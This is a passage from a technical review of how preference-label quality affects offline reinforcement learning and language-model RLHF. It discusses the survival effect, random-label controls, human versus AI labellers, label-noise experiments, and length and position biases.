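where $R$ is the return that followed the action, $V$ is the return expected in that situation and $\beta$ is a setting. If all rewards are zero, every weight is 1 and AWR becomes behaviour cloning. A constant reward can still carry information if some recordings end early. A positive constant gives more weight to actions from long recordings, and a negative one to actions from short recordings. Since preference labels usually don't fix this constant, an arbitrary choice in processing the learned reward could decide whether a robot learns to stay up.

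The table shows raw task reward, averaged over three runs.

| Dataset | Algorithm | Task reward | Constant | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, mediocre policy | AWR | 1,152 | 1,193 | 964 |
| Half-cheetah, many policies | AWR | 4,138 | 3,935 | 3,830 |
| Half-cheetah, many policies | CQL | 5,603 | 1,145 | −512 |
| Medium-sized maze | AWR | 134.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 |
| Merging motorway traffic | AWR | 160.3 | 85.2 | 85.6 |

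With AWR, 5 of 17 datasets met the study's threshold for depending on the reward. Two mazes and the traffic task passed it clearly. A half-cheetah dataset of random behaviour was exactly at the threshold, and a kitchen task passed even though its score rounds to 0.3 with either the task reward or a reward of zero. The mazes depend on the reward because the recorded agent heads for a series of random goals, so copying it does not lead to the test goal.

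The half-cheetah rows show that a dataset's sensitivity to the reward depends partly on the algorithm. On the same recordings, AWR hardly needed a reward but CQL did. An algorithm can also seem insensitive because it performs poorly with any reward. On the half-cheetah's expert data, AWR earned only 468 points with the task reward, while another algorithm, BEAR, earned 11,329.

### Preference studies that use wrong labels

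Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024) report in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* that most offline preference studies have tested their methods on D4RL. To avoid the survival effect, they built new datasets from Meta-World and the DeepMind Control suite. Existing preference methods failed to learn many of these tasks properly, even with a large number of labels, which suggests that good D4RL scores made the methods look better than they were.

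Some newer studies deliberately corrupt the labels. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) flips 10%, 20% and 40% of the labels that are not ties on eight D4RL datasets, and measures both the policy's return and the correlation between the learned reward and the task reward. The correlation can show damage that the return does not. But most labels are still correct even when 40% are flipped, so this test cannot show how a policy would perform with labels that contain no information.

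In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026), performance on four tasks for a four-legged robot dropped for every preference method tested as the share of wrong labels approached 50%, where labels are no better than coin flips. Performance on these tasks can therefore reveal uninformative labels.

In the same study, human labels for a robot hand manipulating a pen contradicted the task reward on 60% of pairs in one dataset and 55% in another. The study calls this noise and concludes, from the experiment on the four-legged robot, that label quality is the main limit on its results with the hand. But random labels would contradict the reward on only about 50% of pairs. With 100 labels, a rate of 60% could just about arise by chance. With many more, it would suggest that people consistently preferred something the task reward does not measure. In either case, a good score on these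 datasets would be poor evidence that the policy had learned the task from the labels.

A reward model's accuracy is harder to inflate in this way, because the model has no recorded behaviour to copy and learns nothing if the labels carry no information. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a language reward model trained entirely on random labels scored 0.532 and 0.452 on two benchmarks where the study puts chance at 0.5. With half the labels random, it scored 0.757 and 0.629.

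### Controls for comparing label sources

Similar scores from human and scripted labels are informative only if wrong labels would have lowered them. Suppose a policy scores 70 when trained with human labels, 72 with scripted labels and 75 with the task reward. If it scores 69 with random labels, the comparison shows almost nothing about label quality. If it scores 20 with random labels, human and scripted labels each gave most of the improvement over random labels that the task reward gave.

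Li and colleagues propose training on wrong rewards as a routine check on offline benchmarks. They summarise the result as

$$\text{bias} = \frac{J^*}{J^* - J_{\text{wrong}}},$$

where $J^*$ is an estimate of the best possible return and $J_{\text{wrong}}$ is the lowest return obtained with zero, random or negated rewards. If the best return is 100, ATAC's results give the hopper data from a mediocre policy a bias of about 12 and the mixed half-cheetah data a bias of 1.7. Two label sources would be much easier to tell apart on the half-cheetah.

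The most direct control for preference labels is to shuffle them among the pairs while keeping the reward model and policy algorithm the same. Shuffling preserves the segments and the number of ties but breaks the link between each label and its pair. The control needs several shuffles, because a network fitted to a few hundred random labels may learn an arbitrary but consistent preference, such as leaning left, that happens to help or hurt the policy. The random rewards of Li and colleagues don't have this consistency, because they change independently at every step.

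Reversed labels are a harsher test than random ones because they favour the worse behaviour, whereas random labels may leave the algorithm imitating the data. Behaviour cloning takes little compute and gives an estimate of how well a policy can perform through imitation alone. Training on the task reward shows how much better a policy can do. As the CQL results show, all these runs must treat falls and other episode endings the same way. They also need the same settings, or at least equally thorough tuning, since picking the best degree of pessimism for each label source can hide a difference between the sources.

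### Comparisons where the labels mattered

The survival effect makes similar offline scores weaker evidence that two sets of labels are similarly good, but some offline comparisons are still useful. If two label sources lead to very different policies, as they did on some of the hopper data in *Uni-RLHF*, pessimism has evidently not hidden the difference between the labels, although the gap between the policies may be due to chance.

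A survival effect may not fully explain the similar averages in *Uni-RLHF*. The main algorithm behind those averages was IQL. In the experiments of Li and colleagues, IQL scored 95 on the half-cheetah's mixed data with the task reward, but only 38 to 71 with wrong rewards. The half-cheetah never falls, so deleted steps can't explain this drop. It is unclear whether IQL also depends on correct rewards for the hopper and walker, because deleting the falls lowered its scores sharply even with the task reward. Training IQL on the original recordings with shuffled labels would answer this question.

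The pilot user study by Shin and colleagues gives the clearest case of labels making a difference to the policy. Six people each compared 100 pairs of clips to teach an agent a goal in the medium-sized maze. The algorithm used 15 of the 600 pooled labels, chosen where several reward models disagreed. The resulting policy scored 122.6, compared with 134.6 for one trained on the task reward and 34.5 for one trained on a reward of zero. Policies trained on a single user's labels scored between 114 and 122.

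The study also tested scripted labels on the same maze, again with 15 comparisons. On a scale from 0 for the study's random baseline to 100 for the task reward, the policy trained on scripted labels scored 86, and the pooled human result converts to 87. With randomly chosen pairs, the scores were 72 for scripted labels and 87 for human ones. Each score averages only three runs, and the two sources did not label the same pairs. Even so, the closeness of 86 and 87 is the kind of evidence offline comparisons need, because a meaningless reward fails badly on this maze. The study does not report how often people agreed with the scripted teacher. They had been told which goal to teach, so they may have agreed on nearly every pair. If they did, the result would not show that strong agreement is unnecessary.

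The objection also applies only to offline training. In the walking-robot experiment, the policies learned from behaviour they generated themselves and had no recordings of good walking to copy, so the survival effect can't explain why human and scripted labels led to similar scores there.

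## Human and AI labels in language-model training

When the policy is a language model, its behaviour is text, such as an answer to a question or a summary of a post. No formula measures how good such a text is, so there is usually no task reward or scripted teacher, and synthetic labels come from an AI labeller instead. Researchers have to compare the finished policies using judgements from people or another language model, or scores from a reward model.

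A single AI labeller often labels every pair in a dataset, so its biases recur throughout the labels. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes human feedback as "high-noise, low-bias" and AI feedback as the opposite. This slightly understates the biases that people share. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) found in *AlpacaFarm* that crowdworkers and AI labellers both preferred longer answers.

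### Length and position

AI labellers also tend to favour an answer because of its position in the pair. This does less damage than a preference for longer answers, because a reward model scores one answer at a time and isn't given its position. If the order of the answers is random, a tendency to choose the first one acts like random mistakes. But the reward model can learn to reward length, since it processes the whole answer, and the policy can then learn to write more.

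*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) measured position bias in three sizes of Google's PaLM 2 model by swapping the two answers and asking again. The largest version chose the same position both times on 18% of pairs, nearly always the first. The smallest did so on 56%, nearly always the second. The researchers therefore averaged the model's probabilities for each answer over both orders. If the model gives 70% to whichever answer is shown first, each answer averages 50% and the pair counts as a tie.

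Random and systematic errors can produce the same agreement rate. Suppose the better answer is also the longer one in 60% of pairs. One labeller always recognises the better answer but reverses 40% of its labels at random, while another always chooses the longer answer. Both are right on 60% of pairs, but a reward model can learn what makes an answer good only from the first labeller's labels.

### AI labels against human labels

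Lee, Phatale and colleagues trained policies on human and AI labels for three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. The human labels came from public datasets, and the largest PaLM 2 labelled the same pairs, so the reward models learned from identical pairs with different labels, unlike those in the later rounds of the walking-robot experiment. The reward models and policies all started from the smallest PaLM 2.

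The table gives the labeller's agreement with people under the best prompt for each task, and each reward model's accuracy on held-out human labels. The last two columns show how people judged the policies, by win rate against the starting model for summaries and helpful dialogue, and by the share of answers rated harmless for harmless dialogue. The starting model's share was 64%.

| Task | AI labels matching people | Reward-model accuracy, human labels | Reward-model accuracy, AI labels | Policy result, human labels | Policy result, AI labels |
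|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 78.0% | 79.3% | 74.2% | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful dialogue | 69.1% | 76.0% | 67.8% | 64% | 63% |
| Harmless dialogue | 72.1% | 72.1% | 69.7% | 76% | 88% |

On helpful dialogue, human and AI labels differed on almost a third of pairs, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.38 if people choose each position in the pair equally often. But in a direct comparison, people preferred the policy trained on AI labels over the one trained on human labels 52% of the time, not significantly different from half. This is better evidence for the claim about label agreement than the running task was, because both policies had clearly improved on their starting point and people judged them.

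The study did not test for equivalence, and it compared one finished policy per label source, so it can't show how much the results vary between training runs. The researchers chose the final version of each policy partly by using a language model to judge its answers, which may have made the policies more alike. The 78.0% for summaries covers only pairs on which the human labeller was highly confident, so it isn't comparable with the 73–77% agreement between people on summaries in general, although the paper presents the two side by side.

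On harmless dialogue, the policy trained on AI labels did significantly better, so disagreement with the original human labels seems to have helped. The AI labeller may have judged harm more consistently than the crowd that labelled the dataset. But the raters scored only harmlessness on this task, so a policy that declined every request would have received a perfect score. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* cites a 2024 study by Li and colleagues in which AI feedback made answers more harmless but sometimes less correct, and a harmlessness score would not measure that loss of correctness.

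### Does a better labeller give a better policy?

Lee, Phatale and colleagues also varied the labeller on the summarisation task. Labels from the smallest PaLM 2 matched human labels on 62.7% of the high-confidence pairs, 15 points below those from the largest. The policy trained on the smallest model's labels beat the starting model in 68% of comparisons, and the policy trained on the largest model's labels did so in 71%. The difference was not statistically significant, and after a correction for summary length both win rates were 59%.

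Position bias may explain why such a large drop in agreement did so little harm. If the small labeller was right on half of the 56% of pairs where it chose by position, it must have been right on about 79% of the rest to reach 62.7% overall. Most of its mistakes would then have been close to random, and the reward model could average them out. The reward model agreed with people on 66.4% of held-out pairs, compared with the labeller's 62.7%, although the two figures come from different sets of pairs.

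In another test, the researchers labelled the pairs with the largest PaLM 2, using two prompts. A basic prompt gave 76.1% agreement with people, while one that included detailed instructions and asked for reasoning first gave 78.0%. The policy trained on the second set of labels had a significantly higher win rate, even though a 15-point difference in agreement had no clear effect elsewhere in the study. The researchers say that two policies are too few for a firm conclusion.

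This test is even harder to interpret because the reward model trained on labels from the basic prompt was more accurate (77.9% against 74.2%) but produced the worse policy. A difference in reward variance could have caused this, but the study didn't measure that variance.

Policy performance also depends on how the labeller's judgements are used in training. In another experiment, the smallest PaLM 2 scored each new summary from 1 to 10 during training, without a separate reward model. People preferred the resulting policy to the one trained through a reward model in 60% of comparisons, or 56% after the length correction. Both methods used the same labeller, but direct scoring applied its judgement to the policy's current summaries, while the reward model had been trained only on older ones.

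### Equal agreement, different policies

Dubois and colleagues collected labels on 10,000 pairs of answers that a version of the LLaMA 7B language model gave to everyday instructions. Some labels came from 16 crowdworkers who had passed a qualification test, and others from GPT-4. A third set came from a pool of 13 AI labellers that used different models and prompts. The researchers flipped 25% of the pool's labels to imitate human inconsistency.

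They then trained a policy on each set with PPO and had crowdworkers compare each policy's answers with those of an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003. The agreement figures below measure agreement with the majority vote of three people. The 58% is calculated from the pool's 65% agreement before labels were flipped.

| Labels | Agreement with the human majority | Win rate, judged by people |
|---|---|---|
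| Crowdworkers | 66% | 55% |
| GPT-4 | 65% | 50% |
| Pool of AI labellers with 25% flipped | about 58% | 43% |
| None (starting model) | – | 44% |

GPT-4 predicted the majority label about as well as another crowdworker did, but its labels produced only about half as much improvement as human labels did. The 5-point gap is roughly twice its standard error, so it could be due to chance, though that is not very likely. The judges also came from the same group as the human labellers, which may have favoured the policy trained on human labels. This advantage was probably smaller in the PaLM 2 study, where the human labels came from older datasets collected by other organisations.

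AI labels were more dependable for choosing a training method. Dubois and colleagues ranked eleven systems once with AI labels and AI judges and once with human labels and human judges. The rank correlation was 0.98, or 0.94 for only the systems they had trained themselves. A method's score could still differ between the two settings. PPO won 47% of comparisons with AI labels and judges, and 55% with human ones. A researcher who only needs to compare two algorithms can accept labels that would be too poor for training a final product.

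Both comparisons date from 2023, and later models have surpassed the ones they used as labellers. Newer labellers may well agree with people more often, but higher agreement alone would not guarantee that the policies match, because the crowdworkers and GPT-4 already agreed with the majority equally often.

### Mixing the two sources

Lee, Phatale and colleagues trained a reward model on both human and AI labels for the summarisation task and found no benefit. The resulting policy beat the starting model 71% of the time, against 74% for human labels alone, which was not a significant difference. A mixture might do better than either kind of label if human labels are noisy and AI labels biased, but every pair in this experiment probably had a human label already, so the AI labels added little new information.

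In *West-of-N*, Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) had more success using synthetic labels on new answers. They trained a reward model on half of a human-labelled dataset. For each prompt in the other half, a language model wrote 64 answers, and the reward model selected the best and the worst as a new labelled pair. Adding these pairs improved the reward model at least as much as adding the other half of the human labels. Policies also improved in evaluations by GPT-4 and a separate model trained on human preferences.

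These labels are rarely wrong because the two answers usually differ a lot in quality. The researchers prove that if the first reward model's predicted preference probabilities are never off by more than $\epsilon$, the label is right with probability at least $1 - 2\epsilon$, given enough answers to choose from. When $\epsilon$ is 0.1, that probability is at least 80%. The guarantee limits how many labels are wrong, but the errors could still all be biased in the same direction. If the first reward model overrates long answers, the selected pairs will tend to contain a long winner and a short loser.

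The review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) describes recent work that combines many biased AI labels with a few human ones and offers guarantees for recovering human preferences. This approach makes sense because estimating one consistent bias, such as a preference for longer responses, takes far fewer human labels than learning an entire reward function.

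### How much noise a policy tolerates

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, added controlled errors to labels for summaries and helpful dialogue. They used a large reward model as the standard of truth. For each prompt, a smaller language model wrote eight answers, which they grouped into four pairs and labelled with one of three kinds of error:

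- random flips, which reverse a fixed share of labels whatever the pair
- Bradley-Terry noise, which produces more errors when the two rewards are close
- Gaussian noise, which adds a random amount to each answer's reward before the comparison

They trained the policies with direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the language model without a reward model, making preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones. They then used the large reward model to compare each trained policy's answers with those of the starting model. Each setting had five to ten runs.

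Another 10 points of label noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points when the noise rate was below 30%, but could lower it by 20 to 30 points when the rate was above 40%. Training still helped when 45% of labels were wrong, but at 50% it made the policy worse than the starting model. This pattern roughly matches the flip-rate arithmetic, in which 100 labels are equivalent to 36 clean ones at a flip rate of 20%, 4 at 40% and none at 50%.

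The three kinds of noise did similar harm at the same rate, even though Bradley-Terry errors should matter less because they fall mostly on close pairs. One likely reason is that this concentration weakens as the noise rate rises. In the summarisation task, a pair with a reward difference of 4 almost never got the wrong label at a noise rate of 10%, but got it about 26% of the time at 40%. The kinds of noise therefore differ most at low rates, where none of them does much harm.

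All three kinds of noise are random, and none consistently favours a feature such as length. The Gaussian noise is meant to represent an imperfect reward model, but it gives each answer an independent error, while a real reward model tends to make the same mistake about similar answers. The AI labels in the PaLM 2 study differed from human labels on 22% to 31% of pairs. That is mostly within the range where noise did little harm here, but the comparison is reassuring only to the extent that the differences were random.

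The researchers also tried keeping only the pairs whose label had an estimated probability above 80%. This removed more than half the data but improved the policies, except when the errors were random flips. They estimated this probability with the same reward model that defined the correct labels, so the test shows what an ideal filter could do. Stronger regularisation, a more common remedy, generally did not help.

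### Flipped labels in existing datasets

Other studies flipped labels in public datasets and used GPT-4 as the judge. In *ROPO*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B on Reddit summaries and two dialogue datasets, UltraFeedback and Alpaca Comparison. In *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's dialogues. The table shows win rates after standard DPO, against text-davinci-003 for UltraFeedback and Alpaca Comparison, and against the dataset's preferred text for the Reddit summaries and Anthropic's dialogues.

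| Model | Dataset | None flipped | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | UltraFeedback | 90.6% | 86.2% | 82.7% |
| Mistral-7B | Alpaca Comparison | 69.8% | 68.3% | 65.8% |
| Mistral-7B | Reddit summaries | 63.0% | 56.8% | 49.6% |
| Llama-2-7B | UltraFeedback | 60.5% | 56.2% | 54.0% |
| Llama-2-7B | Alpaca Comparison | 51.1% | 46.1% | 44.7% |
| Llama-2-7B | Reddit summaries | 56.8% | 42.4% | 35.2% |
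| Pythia-2.8B | Anthropic dialogues | 54.4% | – | 49.0% |

Flipping 40% of the labels reduced performance by 4 to 8 points on the dialogue datasets but by 13 to 22 on the summaries. Liang and colleagues suggest that summarisation is more sensitive because it is a more objective task. Errors already in the labels may also contribute. If 25% of the human labels on summaries were already wrong, flipping 20% at random would raise the total to 35%, and flipping 40% would raise it to 45%. Performance fell steeply in that range in the experiments of Gao, Alon and Metzler. UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4, as Pace and colleagues note, so they probably contained few errors by the judge's standard before the flips.

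Longer training made the flipped labels more harmful. With unaltered labels, Llama's win rate on summaries rose from 49.0% after one pass through the data to 53.6% after two. With 20% of the labels flipped, it fell from 42.4% after one pass to 39.2% after three, presumably because the model was memorising wrong labels.

Both studies also propose training methods that are less sensitive to flipped labels. Liang and colleagues reduce the influence of labels that strongly contradict the model's current prediction, discard the 20% of pairs with the highest loss and replace some of them with new pairs. With 40% of labels flipped, their win rates fell by at most 3.4 points. Such methods can't be expected to remove a consistent bias. If most labels mark the longer answer as better, the model soon predicts them well, and the labels with the highest loss are those that mark the shorter answer as better.

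Small differences between these win rates are not very reliable. When Wu and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels, the win rate for their robust method rose from 56.7% to 61.7%, although the share of held-out pairs that the model ranked correctly fell from 66.2% to 58.8%. The wrong labels probably didn't improve the answers, so something else, perhaps chance, can shift a win rate by 5 points. The win rate for standard DPO fell by about as much on the same dataset. The 90.6% for UltraFeedback comes from an earlier, separately trained model, so the flips may not explain the whole difference in that row.

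### Training on pairs that people agree about

Removing pairs on which people disagree would reduce noise, but it would also change what the reward model can learn. Gooding and Mansoor (2023) tested this in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, using summary comparisons that several people had labelled. All 22 people preferred the same summary in one pair, but they split 11 to 11 on another.

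They built four training sets of 2,000 pairs each, with the highest agreement, the lowest agreement, a range of agreement levels or a random selection. The reward model trained on a range of levels was the most accurate on 1,267 held-out pairs, and the one trained on low agreement was clearly the worst. The researchers also compared the rewards with expert ratings of news summaries, using a rank correlation:

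| Training pairs | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Range of agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |

Pairs with a range of agreement levels worked best for coherence and relevance, on which experts and non-experts often disagree, but pairs with high agreement were much better for factual consistency. The choice of pairs therefore affected which qualities the reward model learned to recognise and its overall accuracy.

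The researchers then trained a small language model with each reward model and scored the summaries with three versions of ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a reference text. The reward model trained on a range of agreement levels led to the best scores, and the one trained on low agreement led to the worst. The one trained on high agreement brought no improvement on two of the three scores. ROUGE is a weak measure of quality. Its correlations with expert ratings in the study ranged from 0.07 to 0.59, and no person judged the trained policies.

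Training on pairs with intermediate agreement between people gave the best results, and training on those with the lowest agreement gave the worst, as with standing and walking in the walking-robot experiment. This is a reason to keep some disputed pairs, but it doesn't mean disagreement is useful in itself.

### When the judge shares the labeller's bias

A judge with the same preferences as the labeller can still detect the damage from random label flips, because the flips don't follow those preferences. The noise experiments are therefore fairly convincing as evidence about random noise, even where the judge and the source of the labels were the same model or closely related. But if Gao, Alon and Metzler's large reward model overrated long summaries, it would have given a higher score to a policy that learned to write them.

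Experiments by Dubois and colleagues show how misleading such a score can be. When GPT-4 provided the labels and judged the policies, stronger optimisation of the learned reward kept improving the results, and picking the best of 1,024 answers seemed much better than PPO. When humans did the labelling and judging, strong optimisation eventually made the answers worse, and PPO did better.

The researchers attribute the difference to GPT-4's consistency, and another comparison supports this explanation. The decline did appear when the labels from the pool of AI labellers were flipped, even though the same pool, without the flips, acted as judge, so a shared judge doesn't hide every failure. But the GPT-4 results can't show whether its labels avoided over-optimisation or whether GPT-4, as judge, missed flaws that training on its own labels had produced.

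Human labellers can also share a bias with the people who judge the trained policy. Crowdworkers in this study rated the small LLaMA policy trained on human labels slightly above ChatGPT, with win rates of 55% and 53% against the same opponent. Dubois and colleagues think this is probably because they had asked ChatGPT for short answers, while training had made their own policy's answers much longer. Human judgements alone would not have revealed the bias towards length, because the judges liked long answers as much as the labellers did.

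In the PaLM 2 study, researchers estimated what the win rate against the starting model would be if both summaries were equally long. This correction reduced the win rate from 71% to 59% for the policy trained with AI labels and from 73% to 61% for the one trained with human labels. Length thus accounted for more than half of each policy's lead over the starting model but hardly affected the comparison between the two policies. This method can correct only for biases that researchers have measured.

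Some of these biases are easy to find before training by measuring agreement separately on pairs where people prefer the answer with the suspected feature and on pairs where they prefer the other. Suppose people prefer the longer answer in 60% of pairs. A labeller that matches them on 95% of those pairs and only 45% of the others still agrees with them on 75% of all pairs, about as often as people agree with one another.
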